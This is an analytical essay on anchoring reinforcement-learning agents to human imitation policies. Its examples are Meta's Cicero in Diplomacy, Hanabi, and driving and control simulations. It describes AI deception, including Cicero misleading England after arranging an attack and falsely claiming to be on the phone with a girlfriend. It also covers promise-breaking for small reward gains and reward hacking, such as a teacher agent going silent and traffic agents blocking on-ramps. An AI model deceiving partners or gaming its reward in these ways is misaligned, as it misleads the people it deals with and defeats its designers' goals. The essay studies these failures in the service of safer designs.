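The KL penalty can penalize an agent for behaving better than people do. If people in some position break a promise 20 percent of the time and the agent never does, KL(π‖τ) is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. With λ = 0.1, keeping every promise lowers the agent's reward by 0.022.

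Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had Diplomacy players in 12 games mark their own messages as true or false. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, counted 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, or 4.9 percent. About a third of the lies mention moves, for example by falsely promising support.

The rules of Diplomacy permit lying, and players accept that a rival's promise may be false. Lying in the game is therefore like bluffing in poker, which doesn't wrong the other players. An agent that lied as often as people do could be following the game's norms. The same behavior would be harder to defend in a business negotiation, where the other side hasn't agreed to be misled.

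Some players complain to the person who deceived them, even though the game allows lying. A complaint may express the kind of criticism that Hart associated with rules, but it may also be a tactic. Like Hart's observer at the traffic light, a network trained to predict moves can learn that a player who complains is likely to attack, without treating the complaint as criticism.

### How Cicero turns plans into messages

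Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe how Cicero works. The team, which included the Diplodocus researchers, had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of these included messages, 12.9 million in total. During each negotiation period, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. **Predict the other players.** The anchor policy, trained on the human records, estimates everyone's orders from the board and the messages Cicero has seen. The planner, a version of DiL-piKL, then adjusts these estimates for reward, so Cicero gives less weight to a promise that its author would gain by breaking.
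2. **Choose orders.** Cicero picks the action with the highest value of u(a) + λ · ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.
3. **Form an intent.** For each conversation, Cicero combines its own planned orders with orders it would like its partner to give. It chooses the partner's orders from those the partner is reasonably likely to accept. A separate model that imitates people fills in both players' moves for later turns.
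4. **Write a message.** A language model trained on the human messages turns the intent into text.
5. **Filter the message.** Several filters reject nonsense, messages that don't match Cicero's planned orders, and some messages that would hurt its expected score.
6. **Plan again.** Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it submits the latest plan.

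The language model had to learn to describe plans honestly from records that contained lies. If the researchers had labeled each message with the orders its writer later gave, a false promise of support would have taught the model to promise support when planning an attack. Instead, they trained another network to infer the orders each message appeared to describe, and used its output as the labels.

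The researchers trained that network without the 5 percent of turns that seemed most deceptive. They identified these turns by estimating how likely the other player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." Removing them raised the network's accuracy from 93 to 97 percent on 194 messages the researchers had labeled by hand.

The language model still trained on people's lies, but a false promise of support was now labeled with a support order, so the model learned to write such a promise when Cicero planned to give support. This method is more selective than copying people's messages and actions together, because it keeps their vocabulary but removes the link between their lies and their betrayals.

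The filters are less reliable. Of 1,013 test messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 contradicted its plan. The filter for such mismatches caught 65 percent of these but also rejected 24 percent of the other messages. By these figures, about 0.9 percent of the messages that passed would still contradict the plan, compared with 2 percent before filtering.

Another filter compares eight possible messages by how the recipient would probably respond. When the differences are large enough, it rejects the three worst for Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues added it to stop Cicero from revealing an attack to the player it was about to attack. The filter therefore favors silence about hostile plans. It would also favor a false reassurance that got past the mismatch filter, because a reassured victim is easier to attack.

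### Sincerity and promise-keeping

A player is sincere if, when they say they will do something, they intend to do it, and they keep their promise if they later do it. Suppose France tells England that the French fleet will stay out of the English Channel, and means it. If Germany offers two minutes later to help France take London, and France sends the fleet into the Channel, then France has broken its promise even though it was sincere when it made it.

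Cicero's training and filtering mainly promote sincerity. But the planner can abandon a promised move when it finds a better one, and nothing requires Cicero to warn its partner. A person who holds a norm of promise-keeping would treat the promise as a reason to make the promised move, or at least to warn the partner of the change.

The planner gives promises some weight through the anchor policy, because people who promise a move usually make it. But the weight is small at λ = 0.003. If people in that situation break their promise 2 percent of the time, Cicero will break its own whenever doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.003 × ln 49, or about 0.012.

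The score estimate also leaves out some of the consequences of breaking a promise. The network that produces it takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages. It therefore gives a position the same value whether or not Cicero reached it by breaking a promise, although a deceived player may be more eager for revenge. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero doesn't model how its messages affect relationships over the course of a game.

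Promises about later turns are even less connected to Cicero's planning. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and the imitation model supplies the rest of the intent. When Cicero promises to help Italy next spring, the promise reflects what people tend to propose in similar conversations, and the planner hasn't selected that move.

### The makers' claim of honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The researchers waited until the study was over to tell the other players that these games had included an AI.

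Bakhtin and colleagues attribute Cicero's success to controlling its messages so that they were "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player on the team, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. He said the language model had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data."

Goff also said that Cicero did better by being honest, even if that meant openly admitting an attack. Players who saw it tell the truth about attacks could believe it when it promised peace. He added that Cicero learned not to volunteer information without a purpose, but usually answered direct questions honestly. Goff was arguing for honesty as a strategy, and that argument gives Cicero no reason to be honest when lying would work better.

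The published simulations don't show that honesty improved Cicero's results. Cicero averaged 32.0 percent of the score when playing with six agents that imitated people, and 35.5 percent when the researchers removed its intents and all its filters. The margins of error are about 1.7 points each, so the difference could be due to chance. The simulation is also a poor test of honesty, because the imitation agents responded mainly to how many messages they received. People may react differently, but all 40 league games used the full version of Cicero, so they offer no comparison with a less honest one.

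### Two disputed conversations

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, dispute the claim that Cicero was honest. In one game they cite, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero reassured England after arranging the attack with Germany.

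The order of the messages is good evidence against an innocent change of plan, but it doesn't show what Cicero's planner intended. In fast games, a separate machine handled each conversation, and another updated Cicero's orders, so the machines writing to England and Germany could have been using different plans. If the promise concerned a later turn, the imitation model would have supplied the relevant moves.

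Cicero could also have simply copied the deception from human play. Its language model receives its conversations with every player, and people who have just arranged an attack often have reason to reassure the victim. The model could reproduce that sequence even if the planner had never calculated the benefit of deceiving England. England was misled in either case, but researchers would need the intent that accompanied each message to find out which happened.

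Bakhtin and colleagues published a transcript in which Cicero contradicts itself for no obvious advantage. In this test game, Cicero played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. Cicero asked Italy to move its army from Venice to Piedmont and bring another from Apulia into Venice, and Italy said it was planning to. Later, Cicero objected to the move into Venice and asked whether Italy would hold there. Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's idea, but agreed to hold and offered support in the Aegean, which Cicero accepted.

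An Italian army would probably have ended the turn in Venice under either proposal, so Cicero gained little security by reversing itself. It also broke no promise, because it hadn't promised to do anything in Venice. The exchange looks more like a change of plan or a language error than an attempt to manipulate Italy, which shows why inconsistent messages alone are weak evidence of strategic deception.

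Another of Park and colleagues' cases doesn't involve the planner. After Cicero went offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because players often chat about theirs. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such messages. This falsehood almost certainly came from imitation, and the game's tolerance of lying doesn't clearly cover it, because it misled the player about whether they were talking to a person.

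### Measuring broken commitments

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero in 24 games that produced 27,665 messages. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero controlled the other countries. Unlike the players in Meta's study, these players knew they would face an AI.

The researchers trained a program to translate messages into a formal description of the moves they mentioned. The program flagged a broken commitment when a player said they would make a move, or agreed to one a partner proposed, but didn't include it in their final orders.

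To measure persuasion, the researchers also needed to know what players would have done without negotiating, so they had people enter their planned orders before each negotiation period and recorded Cicero's plans from its software. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments flagged | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
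|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. About 8 percent of messages from each were attempts to persuade, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It played 99 of the 168 countries, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good.

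Cicero's lower rate of broken commitments depends on counting per message. It sent about 205 messages per country in each game, while people sent about 107. Counted per country, Cicero had about 1.3 flagged commitments per game and people had 1.4. Any one message from Cicero therefore looks more trustworthy than one from a person, but Cicero made about as many flagged commitments over a whole game.

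In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51 percent of the commitments the detector flagged as broken had been broken, and it found 71 percent of the broken commitments. It could miss a false offer of alliance that mentioned no specific move. People may use such vague offers more than Cicero does, since the researchers describe its messages as more transactional, so the comparison may understate human deception.

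By their own reports, though, people lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They marked 318 of their messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people, which is about 5.3 percent of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0 percent of those they sent to people. Players may have felt freer to deceive a machine, or expected it not to hold a grudge. An anchor trained on these games would learn a higher rate of lying than one trained on games among people.

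Players also suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4 percent of the messages it sent them, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from people. But they were poor judges, since only five of the 162 messages they suspected from other people were lies by the sender's own account. Their suspicions are therefore a better measure of how much they trusted Cicero than of how often it deceived them.

### Three explanations of Cicero's broken promises

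Cicero may have broken promises because it copied people, because doing so raised its expected score, or because it made them sincerely and then adopted a new plan. These explanations can overlap, since Cicero often adopts a new plan because that plan has a higher expected score, but they predict different results in some tests.

| Evidence | Copied from people | Produced by reward | Produced by replanning alone |
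|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's plan when it sends the message | May already conflict with the message | May match or conflict | Matches the message |
| Gain from breaking the promise | Often small or absent | Large enough to outweigh the anchor | Often close to zero |
| Training only on honest games | Fewer broken promises | Little change if the gains are large | Little change |
| Keeping the plan fixed after a promise | Little change | Fewer broken promises, unless the first plan was to betray | Almost no broken promises |

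The 24 games can't show which explanation is right, because Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments by comparing messages only with final orders. They count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the speaker was sincere, since it can still mislead the recipient. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect on the partner, but to identify the cause, researchers would also have to compare each message with Cicero's plan when it sent the message.

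Cicero's own value function could then estimate how much it gained by breaking the promise. The 2025 work by Wongkamjan and colleagues uses this function to detect lies by people. Suppose player j asks player i to make a move âᵢ and promises to make a move âⱼ in return. Let aᵢ be what i would otherwise do and aⱼ be what j might do instead of keeping the promise. The method calculates three quantities:

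- **Bait:** uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), which is how much i would gain by accepting if j kept the promise.
- **Switch:** uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), which is how much i would lose if j broke it.
- **Edge:** uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), which is how much j would gain from i's acceptance if j planned to break it.

A small neural network combines these values with the text of the message to decide whether it is deceptive. On 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, including 80 lies, the method caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one true message. Its precision was 95 percent, but with only 20 messages flagged, the true figure could be as low as about 75 percent. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the program could analyze.

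An honest offer can also create an opportunity for betrayal, so a high edge would not prove that Cicero lied for gain. Researchers would need to measure how much Cicero stood to gain from breaking its promise when it switched plans. If most broken promises followed a new message that made betrayal more profitable, reward would be the better explanation. If Cicero often switched between moves of almost equal value, the cause could be random variation in the planner. Running the planner several times on the same board and conversation would show how often it switches by chance.

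In Cicero's design, reward and replanning clearly contribute to broken promises about the current turn. The planner reconsiders its orders after every message, and because λ is small, a modest advantage can outweigh a promise, as it does with stabs. In fast games, a message can also be wrong because it describes a plan that the machine in charge of orders has already replaced.

Copying is a more likely cause of false promises about later turns, where the imitation model supplies the moves. It may also contribute when Cicero plans to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely reveal hostile plans honestly, so when Cicero intended to attack, its language model sometimes had to produce a kind of message that was rare in its training data. People and Cicero had similar numbers of flagged commitments per game, but this is only weak evidence of copying, because about half of the flags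 were wrong and different causes can produce the same rate.

### What filtering the human data can fix

Removing deceptive games or messages could remedy copied deception, but they are hard to find. Players can't reliably identify them, and automated detectors remove too few lies or too many honest messages.

The test of the 2025 detector shows how hard it is to filter out lies. Removing the 20 messages it flagged would leave 61 lies among 980 messages, reducing the share of lies only from 8.0 to 6.2 percent. Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried a language model that judged messages directly. It caught more lies but flagged 45.5 percent of all messages, and removing them would leave a share of about 6.6 percent, higher than with the detector.

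Cicero's designers needed less from their filter because they used it only for the network that labels messages. They describe no similar filter for the planner's anchor policy, which learned from people who kept their promises and people who broke them.

Filtering the planner's data would create another problem, because Cicero uses the same anchor policy to predict its opponents. If it had learned only from honest players, it would overestimate how often others keep their promises and would be easier to deceive. Designers could avoid this with two anchors, one trained on all the records to predict other players and one trained on honest players to guide Cicero's own choices.

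Anchoring Cicero's own choices to honest play would still have little influence at λ = 0.003. If filtering reduced the rate of broken promises in the anchor from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the gain needed to justify breaking a promise would rise only from 0.012 to 0.021, about half the value of the one-center stab in the earlier example. The planner would still search for a better move after each message, and the score estimate would still not depend on what Cicero had promised.

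A more direct remedy would be to subtract a fixed amount from the expected score of any orders that break a promise still in force. A deduction of 0.05 would outweigh the 0.043 gained from the one-center stab. Cicero could still break a promise when keeping it would be disastrous, and designers could waive the deduction if the partner agreed to release Cicero from the promise. But the planner would need to identify which messages were promises and what they required. About half the broken commitments flagged by the detector from the 24 games were errors, so a planner relying on it would often avoid good moves because of promises Cicero had never made.

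## Situations that people rarely reach

Filtering and relabeling human records can improve what an anchor policy learns from them, but can't show how people act in situations the records don't contain. If no recorded Diplomacy game had an announced last turn, the data wouldn't show whether people spare their allies on one. The cloned network would still produce a probability for every order on that turn, and the KL penalty would treat those probabilities the same as ones learned from thousands of examples.

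### Where the anchor is a guess

If the records contain 50 positions of a certain kind and nobody stabs an ally in any of them, the true stab rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the records contain none, the network has to extrapolate from similar positions, and it will extend people's norms correctly only if it has learned what those norms depend on.

An anchored agent plays differently from people, so it can reach positions that are rare in human play much more often than people do. Suppose a position arises only after a player makes three particular choices in a row, and people make each of them 10 percent of the time. People then reach the position once in 1,000 games, so 10,000 recorded games contain about ten examples. An agent that makes each choice half the time reaches it in one game in eight, or 125 times as often. Its expected penalty along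 the way is only about 0.9 nats, and at λ = 10⁻² each choice has to gain the agent only 0.022 for it to choose that way half the time. The anchor's probabilities in that position therefore affect an eighth of the agent's games, even though they hardly matter for predicting people.

Other people can also create unfamiliar situations, as in the driving study's hardest scenes, where the anchored agents caused more collisions.

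### How small errors compound

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed what happens when a cloned policy acts on its own. Suppose it errs with probability ε per decision in the situations the expert reaches, and each bad decision adds at most 1 to its total loss. They showed that its loss over T decisions can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as fast as T²ε, because one error can carry the clone into situations for which it has no examples, where it is likely to err again. If errors had no effect on later situations, the excess would be at most Tε.

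Suppose a cloned driver makes ten decisions per second and errs once in 1,000 decisions in familiar situations. If every error were isolated, it would average 0.1 bad decisions in ten seconds and 0.2 in twenty. If it never recovered from its first error, it would average 4.9 in ten seconds and 18.8 in twenty, so doubling the driving time would nearly quadruple the number of bad decisions. This is close to the worst case, and a clone that sometimes recovers does better.

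Anchored agents have some protection, because they practice in the situations that their own mistakes produce and learn from the reward how to recover. But they learn from it only which actions increase the reward, and they still depend on the clone for what people would consider acceptable in those situations.

### Close to the imitator but far from the people

An agent can also be fully competent, stay close to an imitator of people, and still do things people never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a simple proof in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Let h be the policy people follow and τ, as before, the anchor trained to imitate it. Cloning makes KL(h‖τ) small, and the penalty makes KL(π‖τ) small. Both can be arbitrarily small while KL(π‖h), the agent's divergence from the people themselves, is infinite.

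In their example, the people's coin never lands heads, while the imitator's coin and the agent's coin each land heads 1 percent of the time. Then KL(h‖τ) is 0.01 nats and KL(π‖τ) is zero, but KL(π‖h) is infinite because the agent sometimes does something people never do.

An imitator's small error becomes a larger problem when a reward amplifies it. Suppose that people betray an ally in some position once in a million times, but the imitator's probability of betrayal is one in a hundred. With λ = 10⁻² and a gain of 0.05 from betrayal, an agent anchored to the imitator betrays the ally 60 percent of the time, compared with about once in 6,700 times for an agent anchored to the people themselves.

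The imitator's overestimate can be reasonable. A Bayesian reasoner who starts with no idea of the betrayal rate and sees 98 positions without a betrayal should assign a 1 percent probability to a betrayal in the next position. Ruling out a betrayal takes a lot of evidence, which is missing in rare situations.

### After an unprecedented event

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of learning from data. The imitator starts with every program that could describe how people choose their actions, and it halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. It then shifts weight toward the programs that best predicted the records of human behavior.

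One possible account of human play is that players always spare their allies. A second account, whose program is slightly longer, is that they spare their allies unless a game has an announced last turn, in which case they do whatever maximizes their score. If no recorded game had an announced last turn, both accounts predict the records equally well, so the data can't count against the second. If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the second account keeps about a millionth of the first's weight.

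Every other account also has an altered version that switches to score-maximizing play once someone announces a last turn. After the announcement, the imitator therefore gives at least a millionth of its total weight to such play, and an agent that switches to it incurs a one-time penalty of at most ln 2²⁰, or about 14 nats. The penalty doesn't recur because the imitator predicts from a history that includes the agent's own moves. After a few score-maximizing moves, the altered accounts gain weight and further such moves become likely.

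After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest achievable reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the goal and a number related to the target reward, plus a constant. It doesn't depend on how the demonstrators behaved, so even if they always followed a norm, the anchor would still allow an agent to break it within the same bound.

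The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound either. More records help only indirectly, by covering more of the simple events, so that whatever is still unprecedented takes longer to describe. A second result shows that this helps little in the long run, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

Replacing the KL penalty with another measure can make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues consider limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, only actions that maximize reward become more likely, even if the anchor copies people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that the anchor gives zero probability.

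### A teacher who stops answering

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, played the student and was also the anchor. After each of the student's replies, a second network scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

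The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the penalty was too weak to matter, and when they raised it, the agent learned nothing. They therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and designed its network so that it could not exceed this budget.

The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which earned a neutral score of 0.5, and keeping exchanges short left room for more rewards. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The agents used most of their budget in the first few messages, and after that Mixtral also predicted more empty messages. Empty messages were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget.

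Ignoring a student breaks an ordinary norm of conversation, and the anchor did little to prevent it. When another language model compared pairs of transcripts, it judged the unmodified Mixtral better than the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time. An agent would use up about 10 nats by always doing something that Mixtral does with a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations, so they infer that the agents were further from people than from Mixtral. The inference is plausible, but they didn't check it against human conversations.

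The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can redirect an imitator toward a simple behavior that people would rarely choose, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. It doesn't test the theorem's link between simplicity and high reward, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the score it earns. The researchers also discarded one of four 10-nat agents for learning too little. In 2024, they described current systems, both Mixtral and their own training process, as "too weak to exhibit this theorized failure precisely."

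### How far the theorem applies to real agents

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that it is an ideal of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about networks that come closer to it. They also cite the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

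But a trained network may be confident where an ideal imitator would be unsure. The anchor then protects the norm better than the theorem suggests if the network extends people's restraint to the new situation, and less well if the network is wrong. So if networks differ from the ideal, the proof no longer applies to them, but that doesn't show that the anchor will protect the norm.

The one-time penalty also depends on how much of the game's history the anchor uses. Suppose an agent stabs on five turns. If the anchor uses only the current board and gives each stab a 2 percent chance, the penalty totals about 20 nats. If it also uses earlier moves and raises the chance to 50 percent after the first stab, the total is less than 7 nats. An anchor that uses more history can therefore predict people better but restrain an agent less once the agent has broken a norm.

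The theorem uses the total divergence over the agent's whole life. An agent with a lifetime limit on divergence can keep it in reserve by copying people until the unprecedented event arrives. The Diplomacy agents have no lifetime limit. They lose λ of reward for each nat of divergence, so a switch that requires 14 nats lowers their reward by 0.14 at λ = 10⁻² and by 0.0014 at λ = 10⁻⁴.

A strict limit on each decision would offer more protection. If an agent may diverge from the anchor by at most 0.1 nats per decision, it can raise the probability of an action from 1 percent to no more than about 8 percent. Over ten such decisions, though, it could still have a 57 percent chance of taking that action at least once. A low average offers no protection, since a 14-nat switch adds only 0.014 nats to the average over 1,000 decisions.

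Finally, the event has to be simple to describe. A particular arrangement of units on a Diplomacy board might take 200 bits to describe, which raises the bound to about 139 nats, which is too high to be a concern. An announced last turn is much simpler, and so is a game that lasts one year longer than any in the records. Simple events will keep occurring in the long run, but the theorem doesn't establish how often they occur in a realistic number of games, or whether they occur when breaking a norm would benefit the agent.

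### Hanabi with three players

The best evidence that anchored agents can cope with unfamiliar situations comes from Hanabi. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) cloned human policies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They then improved the clones through self-play with a penalty for departing from the original clone, using the same KL direction as the driving study. The resulting agents were meant to stand in for human partners when researchers test other agents.

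When three copies of a clone played together, they lost all their lives and scored zero in 70.92 percent of games. After anchored self-play, the figure was 0.27 percent. Both figures are averages over two agents. The average score rose by about 15 points, to 21 out of 25.

The clones' failures look like compounding error. One clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself but 18.9 with two improved agents as partners. It had learned enough of the human conventions to play well as long as its partners kept the game in familiar situations.

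The improvement shows that reward can restore competence. A zero score is bad for every player, so an agent can learn from reward to avoid it without needing a norm. To see what the anchor added, Dizdarević and colleagues trained two-player agents with different weights on the penalty. They then measured how often the agents' moves matched people's in recorded games held out of training. The clone itself matched 67 percent of moves in those games.

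| Weight on the penalty | Zero scores in 5,000 games | Perfect scores | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 143 | 33% |
| 0.08 | 0 | 1,351 | 57% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1,821 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 113 | 1,166 | 67% |

Trained on reward alone, with no anchoring penalty, the agent never scored zero, but it lost most of the human conventions and coordinated poorly with the clone. With a heavy penalty, it kept the conventions but also some of the clone's failures.

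The division was less clear with three players. An agent trained without the penalty averaged only 4 points when playing with copies of itself, so the anchor seems to have helped agents play competently as well. The researchers note that scores didn't collapse this way under other training settings.

Even so, these results don't show that the agents kept human conventions in the rare positions where the clones had failed. The prediction scores come from positions that people reached, and most of those games went well. Hanabi also can't test norms that require a player to give something up, because it has none.

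Anchoring helped much less when the agents had little human data. Dizdarević and colleagues repeated the training with 1,000 two-player games and paired the resulting agents with their stand-ins for people. The clone averaged 2.1 points and the anchored agent 12.8. An agent trained to respond to the clone, with no anchor, averaged 19.4. The best agent averaged 21.0, used no human data, and had learned to avoid arbitrary conventions. Thirty minutes of recordings were enough to anchor a driving agent, but serious Hanabi players combine many conventions, and 1,000 games apparently cover too few of the situations where those conventions apply.

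### Keeping a marble within the lines

Imitation can also preserve a restriction that reduces the agent's reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, argue that an agent that stays close enough to a compliant expert will comply nearly as well. They rely on an earlier result that uses the KL divergence between two policies to bound the difference in their expected costs. If breaking a rule counts as a cost and the expert rarely breaks it, an agent with a close enough policy can't break it much more often.

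One experiment used a simulated maze where the agent tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. The marble was not supposed to cross a certain line or enter a certain circle. The agent's reward didn't include either restriction, so the agent could learn them only from 40 demonstrations. It broke them 0.09 times per game on average, while an agent trained on the reward alone broke them 2.0 times. Following the restrictions took about three extra steps per game and lowered the reward.

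This is a success for imitation, because the agent gave up reward to follow a rule that nobody had written down for it. But the guarantee averages divergence only over the positions the expert visits. An agent could match the expert perfectly in all of them, break the rules whenever it started elsewhere, and still have an average divergence of zero.

The main tests all began from the demonstrators' starting positions. When Papadopoulos and Vouros started the marble in new places, the agent violated the restrictions more often, though it still followed sensible paths. They also caution that a small divergence can be harmful if the rare departures are serious.

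### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the agent to a more cautious imitator, which two of them developed with another colleague in 2022. The imitator keeps a set of models of human behavior that are still plausible given the records. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

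Suppose two accounts of how people play an announced last turn remain plausible. In one, players spare an ally 99 percent of the time and stab 1 percent. In the other, they spare the ally 40 percent of the time and stab 60 percent. The cautious imitator takes each action at the lower of the two rates, so it spares the ally 40 percent of the time, stabs 1 percent, and asks for help the remaining 59 percent. It rarely asks when the accounts agree.

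If the true account of people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. The agent's divergence from people is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to people. The imitator gives zero probability to any action that people never take, so the agent can't take such an action without incurring an infinite penalty. This closes the gap in the coin example.

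The method has no practical version yet. Cohen and colleagues describe the exact calculation as intractable and leave open how to approximate it. Designers could train several networks and take the lowest probability among them, but this works only if every action that people would avoid gets a low probability from at least one network. Networks trained on the same records may all overestimate the probability of the same action.

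The method also requires someone to answer the agent's requests for advice. A Diplomacy agent could wait a minute for an answer, but a car entering an intersection could not. Requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but their total can keep growing. For example, if the probability of asking after t decisions fell as t⁻⁰·⁴, the agent would make about 6,600 requests in its first million decisions.

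The guarantee is strongest for norms that people never break. If people stab 2 percent of the time, a perfect imitator will too, and an agent with a low anchoring coefficient can stab more often. The person who answers a request may also give bad advice or favor a stab.

### Penalizing unusual situations

Designers could instead discourage agents from entering unfamiliar situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the penalty on actions with one on the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation.

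A simulated diabetes patient illustrates the difference between a penalty on actions and a penalty on occupancy. The agent's reward favored saving money on insulin, so it learned to give slightly less than the original policy. Each dose was close to normal, so a penalty on actions stayed small. But over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range, which rarely happened under the original policy. A penalty on occupancy measures this drift directly.

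Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the agent's visit rate to the original policy's and then subtracts one. In the earlier example, people reached a position in one game in 1,000, and the agent reached it in one in eight. If each game counts as one visit, the KL divergence between these rates is about 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is about 15.4. The chi-squared divergence penalizes an agent more sharply for seeking out situations that are rarer among people.

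There is a proven guarantee for rewards that only approximate what the designers want. Let r be the correlation between the agent's reward and the true objective in the situations that the original policy visits, and let χ² be the agent's divergence from that policy. The agent is sure to do at least as well as the original policy on the true objective if its own reward improves by at least √((1 − r²) · χ²) standard deviations. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 15.4, the required improvement is 1.7 standard deviations. If the true objective includes a norm that people keep, an agent that improves this much can't sacrifice the norm without making up for the loss elsewhere in the objective.

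In the diabetes simulation, the loss on the true objective was 72,600 under the original policy, 73,400 with the best KL penalty on actions, and 47,600 with the occupancy penalty. The occupancy penalty had a smaller advantage in a traffic simulation, where agents rewarded for average speed learned to block highway on-ramps to keep cars on the highway moving. Human drivers hardly ever do this. The loss was 57,380 with no penalty, compared with 2,280 for simulated human driving. A KL penalty on actions reduced it to 1,330 and the occupancy penalty to 1,150, so even the KL penalty on actions prevented most of the harm. These figures use the best coefficient for each method, which designers couldn't identify without knowing the true objective.

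Occupancy is also harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to tell the agent's situations from the original policy's and calculate the penalty from its output, which is least reliable for situations with few examples. Designers would also do better to compare the agent with human records than with clones of human play. The Hanabi clones spent much of their time in losing positions that people seldom reach, so an agent matched to the clones' situations could learn to visit those positions too.

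The guarantee does not cover any policy that enters a situation the original policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, say it protects only weakly against the worst possible true objective. They train agents against the worst objective that still fits the assumed correlation, and report better worst-case results in five environments. But they note that the correlation does not constrain the true objective in situations the original policy never visits, so the objective could be arbitrarily bad there.

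An occupancy penalty can keep an agent from seeking out strange situations, but people can still put it in one. If the organizers of a Diplomacy game announce a last turn, and people have never played an announced last turn, then sparing Trieste and taking it are equally unprecedented, and the penalty gives an agent playing Italy no reason to prefer either.

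## Whether a model trained to imitate people learns the norms behind their choices

An anchor is more likely to extend people's restraint to situations absent from the records if it has learned more of their reasons. Networks trained to predict people's behavior carry some of what they learn into new situations, though language models are less consistent in games of fairness and trust than in simple lotteries. Even if a model has learned a norm, an agent that maximizes reward may not keep it.

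### The argument from compact prediction

The best case for anchoring has four steps:

1. People's choices in many different situations depend on a small number of expectations and standards, such as that allies leave each other's centers alone.
2. If a network has to predict people in enough situations, representing these expectations and standards is more compact than storing a separate pattern for each situation.
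3. A network that represents them will apply them in situations it has never seen.
4. The KL penalty then holds the agent near the norm in those situations too.

A model trained to imitate people could plausibly learn the norms behind their choices, because knowing those norms would help it predict what people do. In Hart's example, an observer watches drivers stop at a red light. An observer who also knew why they stop could predict what they would do at a temporary signal, or when another driver runs the light.

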